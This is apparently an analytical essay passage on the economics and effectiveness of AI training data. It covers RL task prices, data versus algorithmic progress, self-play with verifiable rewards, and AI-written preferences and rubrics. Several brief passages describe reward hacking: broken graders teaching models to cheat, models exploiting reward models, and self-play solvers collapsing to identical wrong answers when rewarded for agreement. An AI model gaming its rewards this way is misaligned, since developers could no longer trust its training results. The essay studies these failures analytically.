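In August 2025, customers paid $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, a model from xAI. Erdil and colleagues take this as the cost of the computing, because a developer that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output. In their experience, an attempt at a frontier RL task already ran to around 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI had found that such transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. They assume 64 attempts at each task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1:

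500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

A developer uses a task several times, in experiments as well as in the final training run. If a task is used five times, the computing costs $2,400 in total. At the transcript lengths of August 2025, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 for five uses, which matches their advice at the time not to spend much less than $500 on a task.

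If computing costs $2,400 per task, spending another $500 per task pays off when it makes that computing more than 21 percent more productive (500/2,400 is 0.208). Suppose a quarter of a vendor's cheap tasks have broken graders and teach the model nothing. If the extra $500 per task repaired them all, the useful share would rise from 75 to 100 percent, a gain of a third, so the repairs would be worth the money. If only one task in ten was broken, the gain would be 11 percent, and the developer would do better to buy more of the cheap tasks. Many broken tasks do harm by teaching the model to cheat, and repairing those is worth more than calculated here.

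The $2,400 could be too high or too low. The price of Grok 4's output measures what the developer gives up only if customers are waiting to buy that output. Otherwise the relevant figure is the cost of running the chips, which is probably lower. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin has been 33 percent, according to The Decoder. At that margin, $2,400 of sales would correspond to about $1,600 of costs, and the extra $500 would have to raise productivity by 31 percent. But the $2,400 could also be too low, because it covers only the tokens that the model writes during its attempts and not the computing that then updates the model's weights.

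A bigger gap is that Erdil and colleagues don't measure how much more a model learns from a $600 task than from a $100 one. Their comparison of cheap tasks to cheap tires on a Ferrari assumes that the difference is large. So their calculation shows how much a model would have to learn from an expensive task to justify its price, but not that it learns that much. Mechanize also sells the carefully made tasks that the argument favors, and the post ends by inviting software engineers to build them.

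Their price forecast is easier to check. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their best models. Five months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000. A price of $20,000 came up for especially complex software engineering, and one founder said it was possible but rare. Barber and Denain also cite the $2,400 of computing per task, but that figure comes from Mechanize, so it isn't an independent estimate.

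Some Chinese prices are more recent. *AI 数据公司凶猛* ("The fierce rise of AI data companies"; Huxiu, 2026) reported in November that a record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440. A step-by-step record of a piece of office work can cost around 10,000 yuan, or $1,500. These are recordings of people's work, not tasks with graders, and Chinese prices may be lower than American ones, so they are only weak evidence against the forecast. Still, they don't suggest that prices have jumped to several thousand dollars.

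The American prices buy little work. If a third goes to the vendor and experts earn Mercor's average of $90 an hour, $200 buys an hour and a half of an expert's time and $2,000 buys about 15 hours. That time has to cover writing the task, writing the rubric and having someone else check both. Having an expert solve a 100-hour task blind would cost around $13,500 on the same terms. If developers do move to tasks of that length, as Mercor's Foody says they must, a few thousand dollars will be too low. Mechanize may have been right that prices would rise, but expected it too soon.

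The software around a task can cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that copies of websites sell for about $20,000 each. One of their interviewees mentioned prices around $300,000 for good copies of complex products such as the office chat program Slack. If a copy is used for 300 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds about $67 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy adds $1,000.

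A budget of $1 billion would buy 5 million tasks at $200 each. By Mechanize's estimate, training on them would take $12 billion of computing, two thirds of Anthropic's annual bill for computing and infrastructure at the rate of early 2026. At $2,000 each, the same budget would buy 500,000 tasks, which would need only $1.2 billion of computing. A developer with that much to spend would soon run short of computing if it bought the cheapest tasks, so it makes sense to pay for better tasks or better environments.

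### How much of progress comes from data

The prices developers pay for data don't show how much it improves their models. One way to estimate the improvement is to measure how much less computing it takes each year to train a model of the same ability. Epoch AI calls this software progress, and it includes gains from both better data and better algorithms. Epoch's best guess is that the computing needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If it falls tenfold, a model that takes $100 million of computing to train this year would take $10 million next year.

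Epoch AI doubts that algorithms explain most of this, though people often call it "algorithmic progress". DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's training about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two models' designs don't look different enough to account for that.

Epoch AI thinks Beren Millidge has made the best case that data explains why models have improved. Millidge points out that the Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and credits this mostly to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks developers use to test models. Developers now use heavily processed text, much of it written by models, instead of raw web pages. They also pay experts to write questions and worked answers.

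This argument covers far more than expert data. Epoch AI thinks its strongest part concerns synthetic data and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with only 3 percent of the computing used to train the original, and no expert had to write anything new for it. But synthetic data and distillation may not explain enough of the progress in AI, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

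Another explanation is that some improvements in algorithms save more computing as training runs grow. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern held, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23 operations, though the experiments stopped five orders of magnitude short of that. On this account, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from using a few old ones at a larger scale. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right, but that data better explains why models improved over the previous year without much growth in the computing used to train them.

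Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same amount of compute, to see which change helps more. Researchers did roughly this in 2026, on a small scale and for pretraining only. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a publicly documented model recipe (the architecture and training settings), from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public text collection, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of the two from scratch with up to 10^19 operations, then scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

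They expressed each improvement as a saving in computing. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much computing, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The gain from better data was therefore about 3.2 times as large as the gain from the better recipe.

When the researchers changed the text and the recipe together, they measured an efficiency gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years. At least on these benchmarks, that is much less than the 44 times obtained by multiplying the two separate gains. Better text still helped most recipes. The sum of one fixed effect for the recipe and one for the text accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

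The experiment doesn't measure the value of paid experts. It included no expert data, synthetic data or reinforcement learning. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. UltraFineWeb is far larger and was filtered with a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Most of the collections in the experiment are different selections from the same crawl of the web, so the gains came largely from better automated selection of pages people had already written.

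The experiment was also tiny by industry standards. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four million times the experiment's largest budget. The researchers suspect that better data matters less for large models. Large models have more spare capacity, so they can absorb a good deal of junk and still learn from the rest. Very strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Many improvements in training recipes matter mainly because they keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that a small test can't detect. Both considerations suggest that the factor of 3.2 is too high for pretraining at the frontier. Neither is strong evidence about RL tasks, where a single broken grader can spoil every attempt.

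### Whether training on expert tasks carries over to other work

If training on a lawyer's tasks improved a model only at those tasks, developers would have to buy examples of nearly every job in the economy. To measure how much the training helps with other work, a developer could train one copy of a model on expert tasks and another on cheaper tasks, using the same amount of compute, and test both on work from a different source.

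The medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues doesn't answer this, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark. SkyRL-SQL has a similar limitation. Zhu and Kang report that it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini at writing database queries after training on 600 examples. That is a strong result for an estimated $60,000, but the model was tested on the same skill it was trained on.

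People in the industry think how well training transfers depends on the subject. One founder of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Barber and Denain add that training on coding tasks has already shown benefits, which helps explain the continuing demand for them. A researcher at a young AI company wanted tasks that draw on common skills, so that practice on one helps with the next. If the founder is right, a developer can't make a model good at accounting just by generating millions of mathematics problems. But environment startups earn more from elaborate tasks than from mathematics problems, so the founder's claim needs support from someone without a financial interest in it.

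willdepue goes further and says that models would be as good at accounting and at many medical and legal tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had the same coverage of training data in those fields. The low scores on Harvey's legal benchmark fit this idea, but they don't establish it. Programming also has tests that run automatically, and a law firm with a million memos on file would still need some way to tell which were good.

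The same post argues that the last pieces of data may be the most valuable. A model that can do 99 percent of a job still needs a person for the rest, so a dataset that supplies the missing percent could justify a price that nobody would have paid for an earlier one percent gain. This is a good reason for a company to buy such data if it wants to sell a complete service, but the data may not speed up AI progress in general by much, since data on a rare kind of insurance claim, for example, may do little to improve a model at other tasks.

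Huxiu reports that developers have become stricter about the return on the data they buy. According to the report, they now run ablations, training a model with and without a batch of data and comparing the results, and have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be poor.

Even a careful ablation can easily miss a useful batch of data. Suppose a batch raises a model's true pass rate from 50 to 52 percent, and the developer tests the model with and without it on 500 tasks. If luck on each task is independent, the measured difference has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so roughly a quarter of the time the better model will score no higher than the other. With 5,000 test tasks, that happens only about 2 percent of the time. But if experts also have to write the test tasks, at $500 each, the larger test costs $2.5 million. One researcher told Barber and Denain of training-task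 contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, so the test could cost at least five times as much as the batch, although the developer could reuse the test on later batches.

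## Self-play and rewards that a program can check

When a program can check an answer, a developer can train a model on its own attempts without paying anyone to grade them. Researchers call the score from the program a verifiable reward. If the model can also invent the problems, the developer doesn't need people to write those either. This is the strongest reason to doubt that expert data is a bottleneck, at least in mathematics and programming.

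### Go, then mathematics

The best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. DeepMind had trained earlier versions of AlphaGo partly on records of strong players' games. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules and random moves, and learned by self-play, in which a system plays against itself or sets its own problems. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

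Go suits self-play unusually well. The rules determine who won, so a program can score every game easily and without error. The opponent improves exactly as fast as the player, which keeps the games at about the right difficulty. Even when two beginners move at random, one of them wins, so the program can start learning from the first game. A language model trying to prove a theorem, by contrast, may fail every time and have no successful attempt to learn from.

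DeepSeek tried something similar with R1-Zero, released in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any demonstrations. Simple rules rewarded the model when its final answer matched the known answer or its code passed the tests. They also rewarded it for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. DeepSeek didn't use a trained reward model because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit it.

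DeepSeek measured progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. On an average attempt, the model got 15.6 percent of the problems right at the start of training and 71.0 percent at the end. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the final score was 86.7 percent.

R1-Zero did without experts' worked solutions and grading, but it still depended on people. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, much of it human-written text, and the reinforcement learning used problems with known answers. R1-Zero didn't set its own problems, so it isn't strictly an example of self-play. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To fix this in R1, the more polished model, DeepSeek started with thousands of demonstrations. These weren't necessary for high scores, but they helped make the reasoning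 legible to people checking it.

### A full cycle of self-play

Absolute Zero, a method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model write the problems too. One language model takes two roles, a proposer that sets tasks and a solver that attempts them. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, built a version in which a cycle goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it. The program might remove duplicates from a list, sort the remaining numbers from largest to smallest, and return every other one. The input might be the list 4, 9, 4, 7, 1.
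2. Python runs the program twice. Both runs return 9, 4, so the task enters the training pool with that as its answer. If the program had crashed or the two runs had differed, the system would have thrown the task away.
3. The solver tries eight times to predict the output without running the program. If it is right twice, its accuracy is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75.
4. The solver makes 16 attempts at each task it trains on, and an attempt earns 1 if it matches Python's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then updates the model's weights for both roles, using the same comparison within groups of attempts as it would for tasks from an expert.

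A proposer that earns more the more often the solver fails has an incentive to write impossible tasks. The usual remedy, which *CompassPlay* (2026) sets out, is to reward difficulty only when the solver succeeds at least once but not every time:

proposer's reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and otherwise 0

Here s is the share of attempts that succeed. With eight attempts, the proposer earns the highest possible reward, 0.875, for a task that the solver passes once. That success rate, one in eight, is close to the one or two successes in 16 that Mercor's Foody recommends for tasks written by experts. The proposer can adjust the difficulty after every update, whereas a vendor needs weeks to deliver a new batch.

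Pu and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights, and 32 seed tasks. On a separate test, the model predicted about 14 percent of outputs correctly before training and 71 percent afterwards. It also improved at working out inputs from outputs and at writing code. Apart from the seed tasks, nobody had to write or grade anything for this training.

R-Zero works in the same way but doesn't run a program to find the answer. According to *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), the solver answers each question several times and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. It can therefore be used on questions that can't be answered by running a program, but the most common answer can be wrong.

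### When self-play collapses

Pu and colleagues removed the checks one at a time to find out what keeps self-play stable. In some runs, they turned off the filter in step 2, so that any program the system could read went into the pool. In others, they rewarded the solver for agreeing with its other attempts rather than for matching Python's answer. They repeated the experiment in a simple language with 15 operations, in which every program the interpreter accepts returns exactly one whole number.

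| Filter on tasks | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 14% | 53% |
| On | correct output | 71% | 61% |
| On | agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | correct output | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | agreement | under 1% | 18–38% |

The easiest way to make 16 attempts agree is to give the same answer each time, whether or not it is right. Without the filter, the attempts of Python models rewarded for agreement soon agreed almost perfectly, but almost none were correct. The Python models rewarded for correct outputs also got worse, because the pool filled with programs that have no single correct output. For example, a program that prints an unordered set of words can print them in a different order each time it runs. The simple language has no such programs, and the models rewarded for correct outputs in that language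 performed about as well as they had at the start.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. But the filter also works by running the program, so even when the solver learned from agreement alone, Python was still used to decide which tasks were fit to learn from. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can improve without an outside check. To do the same with legal memos, a developer would need something other than Python to filter the tasks.

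The filter can let some bad tasks through without obvious harm. When it admitted 20 percent of the programs it should have rejected, accuracy was still 65 percent, but when it admitted 40 percent, accuracy was 0.4 percent. The model's average over a broader set of tests was still slightly higher than before training, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. The exact threshold may not be reliable. Admitting 5 percent of the bad programs from the start made almost no difference, but when the researchers began doing so after 150 steps, accuracy at step 500 was 48 percent instead of 69 percent.

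Even the stable runs stopped improving after step 440. They had learned quickly for about 160 steps and then more slowly. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks qualified for the pool. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside, which would give people who write good tasks a role even in a system designed to work without them.

A few human examples can make the queries a model writes much more varied. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had models write sets of 1,000 queries and measured their variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of query a set contains. Without examples, the most varied set scored 12.0. Prompting with a standard collection of 175 seed tasks raised the score to 29.1, higher than the collection's own score of 20.0. This doesn't prove that training on the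 queries would produce a better model, and variety is easy to overestimate. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes self-play systems whose questions look different but keep exercising the same reasoning skills.

Setting good problems is a separate skill from solving them, and models haven't always had it. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set Python puzzles for one another. The opponent solved 55.6 percent of the puzzles, and for another 28.2 percent the model that set the puzzle gave a wrong solution. Only about one in six was valid and too hard for the opponent. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

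Other systems have also stopped improving early. In Chu and colleagues' tests, R-Zero and another self-play system got worse after two rounds. J-Zero, which also trains a judge model, kept improving for at least ten rounds, though its judge started as an existing reward model. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 percent on mathematics tests after three rounds of training on answers it had labelled itself, but further rounds helped little or made it worse.

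A statistical example shows why a system that learns only from itself can drift. Suppose someone estimates the average height of a population from 100 people, and heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The estimate will typically be off by about 1 cm. Then suppose a computer generates 100 heights around that estimate, averages them, and repeats the process using the new average. Each round adds a new error, and after 100 estimates the typical error is 10 cm. If half the heights in every round come from real people, the typical error never exceeds about 1.2 cm.

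*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) proves a much more general result for groups of models that train on one another's output. Errors stay under control if every model gets information, directly or through other models, from a stable source such as natural data. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad family of other statistical estimators, not language models trained by reinforcement learning. A program that checks answers can also act as an outside source, because it rejects errors that the model would otherwise repeat. The theory is therefore a reason to worry about self-play mainly when nothing checks the answers.

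### The first success

Even a perfect checker can't help a model that never gets anything right, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. R1-Zero started at 15.6 percent on the AIME, and Pu and colleagues' model started at 14 percent, so both had plenty of successes to learn from.

When a model rarely succeeds at a task, running it until it does can cost more than hiring an expert. Mechanize's figures for August 2025 put the computing cost of one attempt at a difficult task at about $1.50. A task that the model passes once in 10,000 attempts would then cost $15,000 per success. At Mercor's average rate of pay, an expert would cost about $1,650 for one of the 18.3-hour spreadsheets from *FrontierFinance*, so the expert's example is cheaper if the model succeeds less than about once in 1,100 attempts. Self-play can sometimes avoid both costs by having the model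 practise on easier versions first, but a person or a program has to find a series of tasks that leads from the easy ones to the hard one.

In research mathematics, a program can check proofs that models rarely manage to write. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests whether models can prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3 percent, with a budget of $300 for each problem. Lean can check a model's attempts at the other 66, but if every attempt fails, the model can't learn how to solve them from those results.

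### Pretraining without human text

R1-Zero and Absolute Zero depended on pretraining for their first successes, and most pretraining text comes from people. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) reported an attempt to train a model without that text as well.

The experiment started with two small models, a generator and a learner, both with random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language in which every program runs and produces a string of bytes. The learner trains on these strings by predicting each next byte, as in ordinary pretraining.

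Cowsik and colleagues calculate how a string would change the learner's weights and compare this with how those weights have changed over the second half of training so far. The generator's reward is high when the change is large and in line with that recent learning. A string the learner has already mastered gets a low reward because it would hardly change the weights. Random bytes also get a low reward because they would push the weights in an unrelated direction. A reward for difficulty alone would favor random bytes, which are as hard to predict as anything can be but teach the learner nothing.

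The researchers then tested the learner on web text, images, speech, music and DNA without training it on any of them. In each case, its prediction error fell with the amount of computing, C, roughly according to this formula:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

More computing can't reduce the loss below E, and α determines how quickly the loss approaches it. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about 25 percent of the loss above E. Published values of α for models trained on text itself range from 0.048 to 0.099, which corresponds to 10 to 20 percent.

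This doesn't show that self-play trains models better than text does. A model can approach its floor quickly and still predict badly if the floor is high, and Cowsik and colleagues expect the floor to be higher without natural data. They distinguish patterns found in many kinds of data, such as copying and nesting, from facts about a particular world. A model can learn the patterns from invented programs, but it could train on them forever without learning how much notice a tenant must give in Ohio, which is the kind of fact that experts know and developers pay for.

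The experiment is also very small, using models with fewer than 25 million weights, about one sixteen-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers chose training settings by checking the loss on web text and DNA, so natural data slightly influenced the result. A learner trained on strings from hand-designed grammars did better than one trained by self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

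Self-play could be more useful as preparation for ordinary training. A model that started from the self-play weights needed 28 percent less image data and 35 percent less audio data to finish training than one that started from random weights. These figures don't count the computing used for self-play, and the gap in loss between the two models had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

### Frontier mathematics

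Mathematics should be one of the best subjects for verifiable rewards, and progress there has been rapid. The hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, Tier 4, includes problems that would take a researcher days. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 6.25 percent (3 of 48). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 97.6 percent. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen"; henry, 2026) reports that Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved.

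The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. That left 41 private problems, of which Astra solved 40. Some early models may have lost points for correct answers, but this can't explain much of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had deserved credit for all 19 faulty problems as well as its 3 successes, it would have scored only 46 percent.

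OpenAI reports that Astra has also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240. Because the result was new, OpenAI could not have bought it from experts, though it might have bought problems from them that taught the model the methods.

OpenAI has bought difficult math problems from experts. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. OpenAI later ordered harder ones. It bought these problems for evaluation, and *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* includes a statement from Epoch AI that mentions a verbal agreement not to train on them.

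Earlier results suggest that having the Tier 4 problems didn't give OpenAI's models an advantage. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 10 of the 20 whose solutions Epoch AI had kept back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second. The 20 problems may be easier, but if OpenAI had trained on the other 28, its models would probably have scored higher on those.

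This doesn't rule out other purchases for training. In its announcement, OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, but doesn't say how many of the training problems came from paid mathematicians and how many from models. It is therefore unclear how much self-play or expert data contributed to the FrontierMath score. Both may have helped, since a problem with a known answer is equally useful for a verifiable reward whether an expert or a model wrote it.

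### Beyond mathematics and code

Practice in one subject can improve a model's performance in another. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model with 7 billion weights on coding tasks it wrote itself raised its average score on mathematics tests by more than 10 percentage points. But mathematics and code both have answers that a program can check, and both reward careful step-by-step reasoning, so this result is weak evidence that the same practice would improve a legal memo.

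Much less research exists on open-ended work. Yu and colleagues found that studies of self-play are concentrated in subjects with checkable answers, and think that current methods work poorly elsewhere. Chen, Wang and Qu reviewed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that models improve themselves most where the check is strongest. They ranked formal proof checkers as the strongest check and a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest. Their review covers only published work, so it may miss what leading developers have learned and kept private.

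OpenAI's results are at least consistent with this. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 83.0 percent on Tier 4. Astra scored 97.6 percent, gaining 86 percent of the points Sol had missed. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark that a model grades, Astra scored 63.4 percent to Sol's 60.5, gaining only 7 percent of the missing points. OpenAI may have worked harder on mathematics, and full marks on the medical test may be impossible. Still, Astra should have gained more on the medical test if skill at checkable problems carried over easily to medical advice.

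## Preferences, rubrics and tasks written by models

A language model can compare two legal memos and pick one, whereas ordinary software can't tell a good memo from a bad one. If the model's choices are good enough, a developer can train on them instead of paying a lawyer to choose. Models can also write rubrics and practice tasks, the other products that experts sell. All of these cost far less than the human versions, but they can contain only what the model has already learned about the job.

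### AI feedback

The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles about avoiding harm. In the first stage, the model answered provocative requests, then criticized and rewrote each answer using one of the principles. Anthropic then trained it to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using a principle, and its choices replaced human comparisons about harm in training the reward model. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

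The method suited this job because a model trained on much of the internet can already identify which of two answers would help a burglar more, but it is less likely to identify which of two memos misreads a break clause in a lease.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and AI preference labels. AI labels cost much less, so a comparison at equal cost would be more useful to developers.

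### What the same money buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) made that comparison. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) either to be helpful in conversation or to summarize Reddit posts. The human preferences came from existing public datasets. For the synthetic helpfulness data, a model with 8 billion weights wrote both sides of each conversation, using a randomly chosen persona for the user, and wrote two versions of the last reply. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times with the order of the replies shuffled, and the reply it chose more often counted as the preferred one.

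Each model first learned to imitate the winning answers. It then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which does without a separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log (P_new(winner) / P_old(winner)) − log (P_new(loser) / P_old(loser))])

This is the Bradley-Terry formula from InstructGPT's training, with β × log (P_new / P_old) in place of the reward model's score. The loss falls when training raises the winner's probability by a larger factor than the loser's.

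Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. Their synthetic comparisons cost 1.0 cent each for helpfulness and 1.9 cents each for summarization. Nearly all of that paid for the 32 rounds of judging. Writing the conversations accounted for only $16 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarization |
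|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Another model, gpt-oss-20b, scored each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts against answers that people had preferred. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as any of the human datasets. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, more synthetic data helped little and sometimes made results worse. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent.

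Human data became competitive with synthetic data only at a budget of $13,000, and only on helpfulness. At that budget, Llama and Qwen did better with HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators followed written guidelines, than with the best synthetic data, but Olmo did not. The researchers tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have become competitive well below $13,000.

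On summarization, human data never matched the results of synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 59 percent with human comparisons and 72 percent with synthetic ones. Qwen could already summarize fairly well, but training on 230 human comparisons lowered its win rate from 41 percent to 20 percent. It needed about 6,000 human comparisons, worth $7,800, to get back to 41 percent.

On helpfulness, Llama and Qwen did better when trained on roughly 10,000 human comparisons than on a similar number of synthetic ones. But $13,000 buys only about as many human comparisons as $100 buys synthetic ones, and each human comparison improved these two models by nowhere near 130 times as much.

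Banerjee and colleagues found that splitting a budget between human and synthetic comparisons almost always gave worse results than using the better source alone. Synthetic comparisons are so cheap that they outnumber the human ones by 14 to 1 when they get a tenth of a helpfulness budget. The researchers therefore spent 95 to 99 percent of $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data. When Llama was trained on these mixtures, its summaries won 52 to 56 percent of the time, less than with either source alone. The two kinds of data may have taught conflicting styles, since models trained on mixtures wrote much shorter summaries than models trained on either source. The experiment tested only mixtures in a single training run, so it provides little evidence about developers who let a model label the easy cases and send the hard ones to people.

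The choice of human dataset also mattered a lot. SHP, a widely used one, treats a Reddit comment as better than an earlier one on the same post if it ended up with a higher score. Models trained on SHP did worse than untrained models in all three families. Restricting the data to four serious question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a clear difference in score didn't close the gap with HelpSteer3. SHP is "human data" only in a loose sense, because jokes and early visibility also win votes on Reddit.

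It is unclear how far these results apply to expert work. At Mercor's average rate, $1.30 buys 52 seconds of an expert's time. Comparing two of the spreadsheets in *FrontierFinance*, at two and a half hours each, would cost $450, so $13,000 would buy 29 comparisons. Synthetic comparisons of professional documents could be very cheap but useless, because a model with 8 billion weights probably can't build two takeover spreadsheets worth comparing, and a small judge model may be unable to tell which one is right.

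The summarization result is also less reliable than the helpfulness result. Two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs of summaries to check the judge and agreed with each other on only 60 percent, little better than chance. The judge's instructions put format and brevity ahead of accuracy, and models trained on human data wrote summaries that averaged 213 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic data. Part of the synthetic data's lead may therefore come from models learning when to end a summary.

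Finally, the one or two cents leave out the cost of making the generator and the judge, which were trained partly on human writing and examples. A developer can ignore that cost when someone else has already paid it. Banerjee and colleagues think a larger generator might raise the ceiling on synthetic data, which would strengthen the case for using it.

### Rubrics

For long professional work, developers now depend more on rubrics than on comparisons. In the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a small model scored 34.8 percent after training on physicians' rubrics. It scored 32.0 percent after training on rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from the questions alone, and 35.9 percent when o3-mini could also see a reference answer to each question.

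Gunjal and colleagues, who work for the data vendor Scale AI, conclude that expert guidance is crucial, but their results support a weaker claim. In a closely related test, a model trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2 percent, almost as much as with the physicians' rubrics. Training with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers gave 35.9 percent in one comparison and 37.2 percent in another, using what appears to be the same method, so a difference of about a point may be due to chance.

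Reference answers also require an expert, who has to write or approve each one before a model can turn it into criteria. This saves the physician only the work of writing the criteria.

Models seem to be worst at writing the criteria that penalize mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues left these out of the synthetic rubrics, the score didn't change. They suggest that good penalty criteria are hard to generate because the writer has to anticipate how an answer will go wrong. Developers also find this skill hard to buy from people.

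*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gives an example of what a model can miss. A woman in labor at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric gives points for telling her that if the umbilical cord comes out first, she should raise her hips and not push the cord back in. It takes away ten points for suggesting maneuvers she could never perform on herself. Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, wrote ten criteria that were more general, such as recommending transfer to a better equipped hospital and listing the warning signs.

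The model also got the signs wrong on all five of its negative criteria. Negative points are meant for things that a bad answer does, but these criteria describe things that a good answer does, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment" (minus 2 points). The grader adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets. The positive criteria are worth 17 points and the negative ones −17, so an ideal answer meets all ten and gets 0. An answer that gives the same good advice but also makes all five dangerous mistakes would get the full 17 points.

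This fault was probably common. Across 300 questions, answers written by people averaged slightly below zero under the model's rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians'. Training on the model's rubrics could have made a medical assistant worse, even though most of the criteria look sensible on a quick read.

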